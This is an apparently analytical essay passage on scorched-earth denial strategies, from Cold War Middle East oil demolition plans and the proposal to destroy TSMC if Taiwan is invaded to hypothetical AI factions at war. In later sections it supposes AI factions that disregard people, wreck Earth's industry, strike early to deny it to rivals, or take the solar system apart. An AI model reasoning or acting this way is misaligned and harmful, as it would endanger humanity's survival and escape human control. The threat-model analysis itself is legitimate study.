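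Participants disagreed about how much explosive was stored. Hart remembered the Central Intelligence Agency burying a few crates in the desert around 1950 and deciding that it could not hide large quantities from the Bedouin. L. T. Weathers, who coordinated the plan for Aramco, said there was plenty. The official report supports Weathers, since by early 1953 three stores in the Saudi oil fields held enough for both the fields and the refinery. Aramco asked the American government to remove the explosives, but officials thought moving them was more likely to reveal the secret than leaving them in place.

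In early 1952 Aramco stopped planning surface demolitions and would resume only if the Saudis knew about it and agreed. By August 1953 American officials could no longer assume that the plans were current or that anyone trained to carry them out was still there, according to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953).

The planners also had reason to expect local resistance. During the Second World War, British oil staff in Iraq had postponed some demolitions until the enemy was close, then found that the Iraqi authorities had put guards on the installations and were watching the staff. A host government can obstruct such a plan without knowing all of it, as long as it notices what foreign staff are doing around its refineries. An army of the period needed those staff for any careful demolition.

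### Why the plans lapsed

Secrecy was one reason for the decline, but planners had also begun to doubt the military value of the demolitions. In *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War*, a draft policy from December 1953, the National Security Council's planning board thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union could use the region's oil for fighting elsewhere. The oil would mainly fuel Soviet troops in the Middle East. Conserving it for the West's later use now mattered more than denying it to the Soviet war effort in general.

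In 1957 the United States replaced the policy again. The National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* confined denial to direct military action once an invasion had begun or was imminent, because demolition by civilians had proved impractical. It dealt mainly with sabotage, rapid repair after air attack, and plugging wells with the help of the companies and local governments. It also noted that the oil would matter little during the first nuclear exchange of a general war. Disabling a refinery for a year makes no difference to a war whose decisive fighting lasts days. The same consideration would apply to AI factions that expected to decide their war with weapons they already had.

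Everly and Crumpley thought in 1996 that the plan had ended in the early 1950s. Documents released later show that it lasted longer in this reduced form, at least on paper. Its last trace is a question from President Kennedy's White House about whether the 1957 policy was still in force, and the published file contains no reply.

The historian Ervand Abrahamian doubts that the Soviet threat was ever serious. He told IranWire that from 1921 the Soviets seemed to care little about the region unless the West had bases in Iran, and that Western governments were wrong to think the Soviet Union was running out of oil. Malcolm Byrne of the National Security Archive thinks the fear was reasonable, because Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the Second World War and left only in 1946. In either case, an invasion was uncertain, while a leak could have done political damage in any year, which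 may help explain why the planners put secrecy ahead of almost everything else.

### Broken Nest

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and China has vowed to bring the island under its control, by force if necessary. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) argue that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it. A Chinese analyst told them that the Chinese military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

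McKinney and Harris therefore distinguish two ways of preventing an invasion. In deterrence by denial, the defender tries to convince the attacker that the invasion would fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender accepts that the invasion might succeed and threatens to make the attacker regret it. They class their proposal as punishment. Destroying a factory to keep it from a rival does deny the rival a resource, but it would not stop the Chinese army from taking the island, so it is not deterrence by denial.

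The article takes its title from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest. Under the proposal, Taiwan would threaten to destroy the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) if China invaded. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC's supply would leave it short of chips during the war and for years. McKinney and Harris call this a "targeted scorched-earth strategy". They suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once someone confirmed an invasion, and plans to evacuate the engineers who run them. Taiwan might also aim missiles at chip factories on the Chinese mainland.

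McKinney and Harris thought no single punishment would be enough. They added economic sanctions, guerrilla resistance, and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. They also wanted the United States to reassure China that it would not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would have less to lose by waiting.

Their precedent is Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines during the Second World War. Germany depended on Swedish ore and never invaded. How much the threat contributed is hard to say, because Germany could buy the ore for most of the war. But the trade may have made the threat more effective, since invading would have put at risk ore that Germany was already getting. Japan, by contrast, had lost access to American oil in 1941 and had much less reason to leave the East Indies alone.

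McKinney later named two inspirations for the idea in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). One was the older notion of Taiwan's "silicon shield", the hope that the United States would defend an island whose chips it needed. The other was "dark forest" deterrence in the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* series. In the novels, aliens set out to invade Earth in a universe where any civilisation that reveals its position is likely to be destroyed by others. A man stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of both worlds. In the final book he hands control of the broadcast to a successor whom the invaders judge unlikely to use it, and they attack within minutes. McKinney took from the novels the problem of making a threat believable when carrying it out would ruin the side that made it.

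### Objections and replies

David Sacks, an Asia specialist (not the technology investor of the same name), argues against the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He writes that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there and would want it just as much if it were a poor farming society. Losing the factories, he says, would not deter a government that was willing to accept the consequences of invading.

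He also thinks that talking about demolition helps China. In early 2023 Chinese state media began accusing the Biden administration of planning to destroy Taiwan. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, had made the accusation easier to believe by comparing the destruction of the factories to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. That attack killed nearly 1,300 sailors from a country that had been Britain's ally a few weeks earlier. Sacks fears that Taiwanese people who expect the United States to treat them the same way would be less willing to fight.

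Finally, he argues that destroying TSMC's factories is unnecessary because they depend on machines, parts and expertise from American and allied companies. If those companies stopped supplying them, China could not maintain the equipment it had captured, much less keep up with competitors.

Taiwanese officials took a similar position. The head of Taiwan's security service said in October 2022 that there was no need to blow up TSMC, and the defence minister said in May 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States do it. Both statements were about an American demolition, but McKinney and Harris had proposed that Taiwan's own leaders make the threat, with American support. China usually left this out when publicizing the article, along with the condition that the destruction would happen only after a Chinese invasion.

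At a panel discussion in May 2023, Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year and bring manufacturing to a standstill. McKinney answered that an invasion would do enormous economic damage on its own. He also inferred that she would want the United States to keep buying advanced chips from a Chinese-occupied Taiwan, which he thought amounted to trading peace for semiconductors.

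His first reply is fair, because the sensible comparison is between an invasion with demolition and one without it, and Flournoy's figure doesn't separate the two. His second is less convincing, because Flournoy may have been thinking of a war that China might lose. McKinney and Harris's automatic mechanism would go off once an invasion had been confirmed, even if Taiwan later drove the invaders back. The American oil policy was more cautious, since officials could order demolition only when they saw no reasonable chance of keeping an oil field.

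McKinney replies to Sacks that the factories can matter even if China's political motive for taking Taiwan remains. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded, so its leaders must be weighing the gains and losses. In 2022, the Chinese economist Chen Wenling publicly called for seizing TSMC. McKinney also thinks that Chinese engineers would eventually get captured factories working well enough, as they had with an older generation of chipmaking machines, and that telling China the factories would be useless without foreign help is almost an invitation to try.

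An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose China's leaders value control of the island at 60 units, expect to lose 50 by invading, and would gain another 20 by capturing working factories. If Taiwan destroyed the factories, China would lose 30 units because it could no longer buy their chips. An invasion would then be worth 30 units if the factories survived and minus 20 if they did not. China's leaders would do better not to invade if they thought the chance of demolition was above 60%. But if control of the island alone were worth 100 units, they would gain by invading even if demolition were certain. Sacks's first argument is, in effect, that the value is that high. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it is, and the public statements on either side are weak evidence.

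The example also shows why McKinney criticises American limits on selling chips to China. A threat to destroy something works best against a rival that already benefits from it in peacetime. If China had replaced most Taiwanese chips with its own, so that it lost 10 units without them instead of 30, it would still break even if demolition were certain. If its efforts to replace them failed, capturing the factories would look more attractive.

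### Disabling the machines from a distance

TSMC's most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could shut the machines down remotely, and McKinney writes that the Dutch government had rehearsed using this ability. Soon afterwards, Taiwan's technology minister implied that ASML could send the command over the internet.

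McKinney now considers this a cleaner way to achieve what he and Harris wanted. ASML could disable many machines at almost the same time, without bombs and with less risk of accidental destruction. He also thinks the threat is more believable coming from a foreign company and government, because they would not be wrecking their own country's main industry.

A shut-off would do less harm to the people who live and work nearby, and the factories could restart if the invader withdrew. Speer proposed much the same for German factories in 1945, when he urged Hitler to paralyse them instead of blowing them up. But the captor would hold intact machines and could spend years trying to restart them. It is not publicly known whether ASML's shut-off damages any parts or only locks the software. If it only locks the software, a captor with good engineers could get the machines running quickly.

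A command to disable the machines also has to reach the factories. Fifteen undersea cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese ships have cut the two that serve the Taiwanese island of Matsu, apparently by accident. China could cut the others before invading and jam satellite signals. McKinney recommends better satellite connections. Alternatively, the machines could be designed to stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Cutting the cables would then shut the factories down, but an earthquake or a fishing boat's anchor might also damage the cables and cause an accidental shutdown.

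As of late 2026, no government has publicly adopted the demolition threat, and remote disabling is the closest option officials have openly discussed. Two things have changed since the original article. Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine by 2025, which weakens the argument that captured factories would be useless without ASML, although the machine was not yet making working chips. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The more it makes there, the less the United States would lose if the factories in Taiwan stopped. That would make American support for disabling them easier to believe, but it would also give Taiwanese people more reason to resent it.

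### What makes the threat believable

A threat to destroy one's own industry is weak because, once the invasion has happened, carrying it out no longer prevents anything and ruins one's own country. China might therefore expect Taiwan's leaders to hesitate. Japan's ultimatum at Balikpapan and President Bush's warning to Iraq both failed against opponents who were about to lose the oil anyway, but a government hoping to keep its people employed after a defeat would be easier to dissuade.

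An automatic trigger prevents hesitation, but it also removes the chance to correct a mistake. If a trigger had a 1% chance each year of going off without an invasion, it would have about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. Someone also has to define an invasion precisely enough for a machine or a duty officer to recognise one. A blockade, a cyberattack or the seizure of a small island may not count, and an attacker could stop just short of the definition. Waiting for more certain proof would give the attacker more time to reach the factories before the trigger goes off.

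The American and British oil planners had the opposite problem. They wanted senior politicians to make the decision, and each government to seek the other's agreement before giving an order. In 1952 the British warned that a Soviet advance into Iraq might leave no time to consult anyone, and suggested letting regional commanders give the order once the governments had agreed in principle. The Americans doubted that a field commander should have that power, and neither government found a procedure that was both quick and careful.

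Letting an outsider decide whether to destroy an industry can solve the problem of hesitation, because the outsider loses less by doing it, but this also makes the outsider harder to trust. Saudi Arabia would have lost its income to protect a war effort run from Washington and London, and Taiwanese people who heard American commentators discuss bombing TSMC could see that they would suffer most of the harm. If the people whose industry would be destroyed agree to the plan, they can help prepare it, and the attacker has less chance of turning them against their ally. But they could also withdraw their consent when the invasion comes, which is when the threat has to remain credible. An AI faction based mainly in space could threaten Earth more believably than one that depended on the planet, and people on Earth would probably have no say in either threat.

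A more recent proposal is to sabotage AI projects themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will not let a rival gain a decisive lead by building a superintelligent AI. A state that feared such a lead would disrupt the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on its data centres. Each side would hold back for fear of sabotage, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Unlike an oil field in Iraq or a factory in Taiwan, the target would be something the rival had built, so the saboteur would lose little by destroying it. The threat is therefore easier to believe than Taiwan's, but the trigger is harder to define. Soldiers landing on a beach are visible, whereas a state would have to guess from intelligence reports how close its rival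 was to a decisive lead. It might attack a project that posed no such danger or miss one that did.

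## What Earth is worth to each side and what destroying it would take

A rival could want Earth for its working industry, for the sunlight that reaches it, or for its rock and metal. Their value to a warring faction changes as mines, power stations and computers spread into space. In late 2026 almost every factory is on Earth, so whoever holds the planet holds nearly all the capacity to build more. Once machines can use sunlight and rock in bulk elsewhere, Earth's share of the total becomes very small. Physicists know these quantities well, but how fast factions would spread into space is much less certain. The estimates below of what factions would gain by denying Earth to each other are inferences from physics and the contest formula.

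### Sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that, the figure Yudkowsky used in the MIRI post on why superintelligences would not spare Earth's sunlight. The fraction comes from dividing Earth's radius (6,371 km) by its distance from the Sun (149.6 million km), squaring the result and dividing by four. Earth's share is 173,000 terawatts, roughly 9,000 times the power humanity now uses.

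Yudkowsky was answering the hope that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The tiny fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth also limits what a faction could gain by denying the planet to a rival. If both sides could already collect sunlight anywhere in the solar system, a rival deprived of Earth's share would lose only 4.5 parts in ten billion of what was available.

Sparing Earth could mean giving up far more sunlight than the planet receives. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, they would have to leave a gap about 860,000 km across for Earth's light, because the Sun is so wide. The gap would let through 14 parts in a million of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times what Earth receives. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that missed the planet, but a faction in a close race might not wait for them to be built. If it left no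 gap, Earth would go dark and then freeze, even if the faction had not meant to deny the planet to anyone.

### Rock and metal

Earth has a much larger share of the solar system's rock than of its sunlight.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to lift 1 kg away for good (megajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.012 | 3 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 |
| Mars | 0.11 | 13 |
| Venus | 0.82 | 54 |
| Earth | 1 | 63 |
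| Jupiter | 318 | 1,770 |

Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets but only about 0.2% of the mass of all eight planets, because Jupiter alone has 318 times Earth's mass. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. A faction that needed iron and silicon on a planetary scale would find about half of the obvious supply on Earth. That material would also be the hardest to lift, since Earth has the strongest gravity of the rocky planets.

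It might never need that much. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how automated machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, where factories make it into collectors that send power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that hits them, a tenth of that power goes into lifting rock, and turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

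On these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four. The area of the collectors grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶, doubling every seven months on average. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details matter little as long as each round of collectors supplies enough energy to build a larger one. But they assume that the machines can build everything they need on Mercury, and they mention unsolved problems such as how to cool the planet's core as the machines dig into it.

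One proposed swarm of solar collectors would use half of Mercury's mass, which is less than 3% of Earth's. A rival could therefore capture nearly all of the Sun's output without Earth's rock, and starting elsewhere would be easier.

Earth's matter would be worth more to a faction that wanted as much mass as possible, for example to build computers. The essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that AIs will eventually turn most of the Sun into machines, probably within 10,000 years, and that rivals who cannot coordinate have a strong incentive to do this quickly. Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass, but the essay considers it more important as a first step, since converting it would probably provide enough computing power to work out how to use the Sun. Mercury or Venus might serve the same purpose, though, so destroying Earth might not stop a rival that could reach them.

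### Three stages

Earth's share of the solar system's sunlight and rock stays the same throughout, but how much of the rest the factions can use changes.

In the first stage nearly all industry is on Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Very little of that is in space, though several large technology companies plan to put AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and more constant. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) concludes that orbital data centres probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030. That estimate assumes no transformative AI, which could speed up the move to orbit considerably.

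In the second stage, factories in space are similar in size to those on Earth. In the third, Earth is a tiny part of the total. If factions captured all of the Sun's output, Earth's share would be 4.5 parts in ten billion, equal to its share of sunlight.

The denial gain closely tracks Earth's share of all industry. Suppose the retreating side holds a quarter of the industry off Earth, and its rival would otherwise capture all of Earth's industry intact. Under the ratio formula for contests, the denial gain is then a quarter of Earth's share.

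| Stage | Earth's share of industry | Retreating side's chance if Earth is intact | Chance if Earth's industry is destroyed | Denial gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all industry on Earth | 99% | 0.25% | 25% | 24.75 points |
| Industry split evenly | 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Nearly all industry in space | 1% | 24.75% | 25% | 0.25 points |
| All of the Sun's output in use | 4.5 parts in ten billion | just under 25% | 25% | about a hundred-millionth of a point |

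The incentive is therefore strongest early, about two billion times larger in the top row than in the bottom one. The gain in the bottom row, about one part in ten billion, falls within the range Christiano gave for the share of resources needed to spare everyone, so the slight preference for human survival he had in mind might well save people from scorched earth in the last stage. That preference would do little against the gain in the top row.

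The top row applies only if the retreating side's bases can survive without Earth. Orbital data centres could not. According to Forethought's report on them, operators would launch perhaps 38% more supporting hardware, such as solar panels and racks, because nobody can swap out failed chips in orbit. A faction that ran on such computers would need new chips from Earth within a few years, so wrecking Earth's chip factories would slowly destroy the faction too. It has an incentive to destroy them only once it has a base that can mine, make chips and repair itself. If no such base existed until space held 10% of all industry, the denial gain would start at 22.5 points and shrink from there.

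### How long the early stage might last

Two estimates suggest that a fully automated economy would double in size about once a year. *The industrial explosion* bases its estimate on how quickly robot factories could copy themselves with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government records of what each industry buys from every other. Both assume the economy is already fully automated, so neither estimates when this growth would begin. Better technology could make the economy double faster.

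If factories on Earth and in space doubled at the same rate, Earth's share of industry would stay the same until Earth reached a limit, most likely heat. Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Industrial heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would cause roughly 3°C of warming, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. World energy use would reach that level after six or seven doublings from today. After about 13 doublings it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and the surface would be far too hot for people or crops.

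A faction that did not care about people might continue well past the first of these points. This racing could ruin Earth before any side considered destroying it to keep it from a rival.

If Earth's industry stopped growing when space industry was one four-hundredth as large, space industry would catch up after just under nine doublings, and Earth's share of all industry would fall to 1% after about fifteen. The dangerous period would last well over a decade with yearly doublings and about fifteen months with monthly ones. Forethought's 2025 essay says monthly doublings probably won't come soon after AI becomes as capable as people, but a later note in it says they are more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly.

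### Pulling the planet apart

Wrecking Earth's surface would still leave its rock and metal for a rival to use. Separating all of Earth's matter against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules.

- The Sun gives off that much energy in 650,000 seconds, or about a week.
- A faction that commanded 1% of the Sun's output would need about two years.
- The sunlight that falls on Earth would take about 45 million years to supply it.

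These are minimums, since real machines waste most of the energy they use. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about losses, only a thirtieth of the collected sunlight goes into lifting matter, so a faction that captured 1% of the Sun's output would need about 60 years to take Earth apart. Mercury would be much easier, since taking it apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in under 80 minutes.

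No faction confined to Earth could destroy it. One that commanded 1% of the Sun's output would have more than 20 million times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth, and it would gain almost nothing by destroying the planet. Rob Wiblin points out in a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Earth's completely predictable orbit makes it easy to find, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could defend it.

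Breaking up Earth would not keep its matter from a rival. The iron and silicon would keep circling the Sun as rubble, and whoever held that region could use them more easily than before because they would already be out of Earth's gravity. Breaking up the planet and also throwing the pieces out of the solar system would take nearly three times as much energy as breaking it up alone, or about three weeks of the Sun's output. A faction could instead guard the rubble, but if it were strong enough to do that, it could have guarded the planet.

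### Wrecking the surface

People and factories depend on a thin layer at the surface, and ruining it would take a tiny fraction of the energy needed to pull the planet apart. Even boiling away the oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, less than a fifty-thousandth as much. A much smaller temperature change would end farming across most of the world. Stopping factories takes far less energy than that, as when one hole in the Dnieper dam stopped its power station.

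How much a rival AI would lose from such damage depends on how quickly it could rebuild. If surviving factories can copy themselves, the repair time grows slowly with the amount destroyed. If industry doubled every year, a captor left with a tenth of Earth's industry would recover in a little over three years, and one left with a thousandth would recover in about ten. Destroying more of the last 1% would therefore take effort and gain the retreating side relatively little, unless it could destroy everything.

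Rebuilding could take much longer if the surviving tenth lacked an essential step of production. Forethought's 2025 essay notes that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output, because so many steps happen in different places. By the time of a war, AI factions might have set up these steps in more places, so this may mostly be a problem in the first few years.

An AI captor would want to restore power stations and chip factories, but it might see no reason to restore the farmland, clean water and mild climate that people need. Ruining the climate would also deny the captor very little, since machines can work in conditions that people cannot survive. A careful losing side would therefore attack industry and leave the living world alone. But people rely on the same power grids, ports and water systems as factories, and a losing side that didn't care about people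 would have no reason to limit the harm to them.

MIRI's post illustrates how little energy people need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive uses about 800 gigawatts in total, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Feeding everyone takes far more sunlight, because crops store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them. Even so, people would not die from a scarcity of energy in this kind of war.

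### What the attacker came for

The attacking side also has reasons to be careful. In *Fireside Friday*, the military historian Bret Devereaux (2020) thought that a fleet in orbit could not force a planet to surrender without landing troops, though this often happens in science fiction. Conquerors since the rise of farming have mostly wanted productive people and the things they have built. Enough bombardment to beat a prepared defender would destroy whatever the attacker had come for, whether a supply base, an economy, a population or a habitable world.

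His evidence is that dug-in soldiers can survive very heavy fire. At Verdun in 1916, German guns fired about 1,200 tons of explosives in two days, and enough French defenders survived to stop the assault. In July 1944 the Allies dropped more than six times as much on seven kilometres of German front in under three hours, and the defenders still held. He also argues that bombing civilians has never by itself made a population give up a war. Controlling a planet would therefore take ground forces, and probably a long occupation.

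If AI factions fought the same way, an attacker that wanted Earth's industry would have to advance slowly, site by site, giving the losing side time to wreck whatever it was about to lose. An attacker in a hurry would have to destroy much of the industry it wanted. But Devereaux was writing about human armies, and robots that do not need to win over a population might take factories much faster.

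His argument also weakens with each stage. When Earth holds nearly all industry, the attacker has good reason to spare it, and the danger comes mostly from the retreating side. Once Earth holds only a tiny fraction, the retreating side gains nothing by ruining it, but the attacker also has no reason to keep its own weapons from doing so. People's safety would then depend on whether either side cared about them or whether Earth was out of the way of the fighting.

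### If growth on Earth settled the contest

One objection to this account is that the contest might be over before anyone had much in space. Forethought's 2025 essay explores this possibility for countries. It argues that once AI can do nearly all work, including building more machines, economies may grow faster the larger they get, so a lead would widen even without a war.

The essay models this with a formula in which each side's growth rate is proportional to its size. The formula is the same for both sides, so the smaller one falls behind only because it started smaller. Suppose one faction has 60% of the economy and the other 40%, and they do not trade or share technology. The larger side has 86% of the total once it has grown tenfold, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold.

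Forethought finds several weaknesses in the argument. A side with less than half the economy cannot pull away if the others trade with each other. Cutting off trade would also reduce the leader's output considerably for a time, although a short slowdown might be worth accepting for lasting dominance. Forethought is most convinced by the objection that the side behind can copy new technology more easily than the leader can invent it. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. Rival AI factions at war would presumably make that effort, but they would also be unusually good at stealing technology from each other.

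If the objection is right, Earth's industry is worth even more early on than the table suggests, because capturing it speeds up all later growth. But a faction that lost everything on Earth before it had a self-sufficient base elsewhere would have no wider war to win, and so no strategic reason to destroy anything. Fast growth on Earth would strengthen the incentive to destroy its industry but shorten the period in which that incentive applies.

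It could also tempt a faction to strike before it had lost anything. Suppose a faction has 30% of the industry on Earth and 60% of a much smaller industry in space. Destroying everything on Earth, including its own factories, would raise its share of the total from about 30% to 60%. If it also expected to fall further behind every month, it would do best to strike early, while it still had people and machines near its targets. An early strike would put people at greater risk than destruction during a retreat, because a faction that was only being outgrown might not look as if it was losing a war.

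Forethought also argues that space would matter even if Earth decided who was ahead. A lead in technology would fade once there was nothing left to invent, because the others would catch up. But a leader that claimed most of the solar system while ahead could keep its share permanently. This gives a faction another reason to worry about a rival controlling Earth early on, when that control decides who can reach the rest of the solar system first.

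### What a faction could carry away

The Soviet Union moved its factories east by rail in 1941, but a faction leaving Earth would have to use rockets. In the mid-2020s all the world's rockets together lifted a few thousand tonnes a year, mostly to low orbit. At 3,000 tonnes a year, four weeks of launches would move about 230 tonnes. Everything people have built weighs roughly a trillion tonnes. With a thousand times today's launch capacity, a faction could remove about 230,000 tonnes in four weeks, which is less than a millionth of that total.

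Energy sets a higher limit. If the faction could spend all the energy the world uses in four weeks on lifting, with no losses, it could move about 700 million tonnes out of Earth's gravity. That is less than 0.1% of everything people have built, by mass. Lifting all of it would take more than a century at the same rate.

Weight is a poor measure of value, however. Suppose the faction's best computers and machine tools were worth $2 million a tonne. A load of 230,000 tonnes would then be worth $460 billion, or about 0.1% of the world's physical capital. Losing it would barely affect the rival, but the load might greatly help the departing faction. If the faction's space industry was worth $1 trillion and its rival's $3 trillion, the three options would give it quite different chances.

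| What the departing faction does | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Leaves everything | 0.25% |
| Strips $460 billion of equipment | 0.36% |
| Destroys Earth's industry | 25% |
| Does both | 33% |

Stripping looked much better in the worked example of a contested industrial region, where moving 5 of 20 units was as useful as destroying all 20. Here, the faction can move only a small share of what is on Earth, so stripping could not replace destruction in the early stage, when the incentive to deny Earth is strongest. It becomes a better substitute as the space industry grows, but by then there is less reason to do either.

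A seed that could copy itself would change this, since a small load could grow into a large industry. Armstrong and Sandberg reviewed designs for such machines. A conservative one from 1980 weighs 500 tons and takes 500 years to copy itself, so it would be useless in a war. They guess that a seed could weigh 30 grams, based on plant seeds and bacteria, but nobody knows how to build one that small. A faction with a good seed between these sizes would probably have sent one into space long before it started to lose on Earth.

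Knowledge is the easiest thing to take from Earth. Stored at the density of DNA, all the world's data in the early 2010s would have weighed a few grams, and a faction could send its designs by radio without launching anything. But to keep that knowledge from a rival, the faction would also have to erase every copy it left behind, and the rival might already have its own.

People would be much harder to move. Together they weigh about 400 million tonnes, not counting the air, food and shelter they would need. A faction with room for 230,000 tonnes of its best machines would be unlikely to give up much of that room for people.

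## Whether war in space favours the attacker or the defender

How much a retreating faction gains by wrecking Earth depends on what its rival could otherwise do with the planet, and therefore on how easily a force in space can seize and hold things. If the rival could capture Earth in working order, wrecking it would deny the rival something useful. If weapons could ruin Earth but nobody could take it intact, wrecking it would deny the rival much less, although a rival that already had factories there could still lose them. If Earth were easy to defend, its holder would not have to retreat and attackers could not wreck it from outside.

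Defence dominance means that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Several writers on the far future expect this in space, but they mostly consider distances far greater than the width of the solar system.

### A war between galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in detail in November 2025 that war in space favours the defender, and Wiblin retold the argument in his 2026 video. Millidge imagines two equally strong civilisations about 2.5 million light years apart, each using the energy of a whole galaxy. He assumes they have the best technology that known physics allows, and considers three kinds of weapon.

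The first is a laser beam powered by the collectors around many stars. Wiblin puts its power at 10³⁵ watts, enough to break Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. (He says a few millionths, but dividing the energy required by that power gives thousandths.) The beam arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after 5 million years, but a small habitat that keeps changing its orbit at random could be almost anywhere by then.

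The second is a projectile travelling at close to the speed of light, which can steer towards a target as it approaches. At 90% of light speed, the defender would have more than 250,000 years of warning if it saw the launch. The defender could make the projectile miss with a slight push sideways, without having to destroy it.

The third is an invasion fleet. It has to slow down on arrival, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years as it did. It would then fight at the end of a supply line millions of light years long, against an enemy with all its industry nearby.

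Millidge concludes that a careful defender would spread out into billions of moving habitats, with sensors and lasers everywhere and spare factories hidden in the dark. This is less efficient and slows down any mind whose parts are far apart, but an attacker would use more resources in the war than it could gain by settling the ruins. He allows that an attacker might fight at a loss if it wanted to destroy the other civilisation as an end in itself. He also thinks a young civilisation, still clustered around its stars and planets, could lose everything to a first strike that takes few resources.

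Earth is in that second position. Wiblin says people will be as vulnerable as possible while they live on a few predictable bodies, and he includes a swarm of collectors around the Sun among those bodies.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, objects that laser beams spread out. Millidge imagined mirrors thousands of kilometres wide. By the standard formula, visible light from a mirror 5,000 km wide would spread to nearly 6 million km across by the time it reached the next galaxy. Focusing the beam on an area the size of Earth would take an array about 2.3 million km wide, which would fit easily within a swarm of collectors around one star. The critique greatly overstates the width needed, so its objection doesn't rule out the beam, though the array would have to be larger than Millidge described.

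The critique also says that pushing a projectile aside would take far more energy than Millidge implies, about 10²⁰ joules for one weighing a million tonnes. Even if that is right, launching the projectile at 90% of light speed would take about a million times as much energy, so the defender would keep its advantage. A better objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides. If one faction is already losing, the other might have the resources to attack despite the defender's advantage.

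### The same weapons inside the solar system

Millidge thinks attack and defence would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions sharing a galaxy, with the defender keeping only a small advantage. The distance from Earth to the Sun is more than a hundred billion times shorter than the distance in his main example, which removes most of the delay that protected his defender.

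Suppose a target in space can accelerate at a thousandth of Earth's gravity. The table shows how far it could move off its expected path between when the attacker sees it and when the beam lands.

| Distance between attacker and target | Delay | Distance the target could move |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 3 cm |
| Earth to Mars, at their closest | 6 minutes | 0.7 km |
| Earth to Mars, at their farthest | 45 minutes | 35 km |
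| Earth to Neptune | 8 hours | 4,400 km |

Focusing a beam is also easy at these distances. From as far away as the Sun, a mirror about 90 metres wide could concentrate visible light on a patch of Earth 2 km across. A ship could dodge such a beam near Neptune but not near the Moon. A factory on Earth could not dodge it, although clouds would partly protect the factory.

Anders Sandberg, who worked out how machines might take Mercury apart, takes a similar view in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, so they have time to move. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are all serious dangers. He thinks war may be unlikely at some scales and likely at others, and that several warring parties would find it hard to share one solar system.

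*3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives another reason to doubt that they could share it. A faction that started building solar collectors slightly earlier than its rival might have about five times as much energy after some 36 years, and could use it to destroy the rival. It could also build collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's. Shading Earth in the same way would deny a rival the planet's sunlight without any weapons. A commenter replied that a faction able to build such a swarm would not let another get a year's head start. That seems likely in an open race, but a faction that had just lost its factories on Earth might be unable to keep up.

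### Attacking Earth from above

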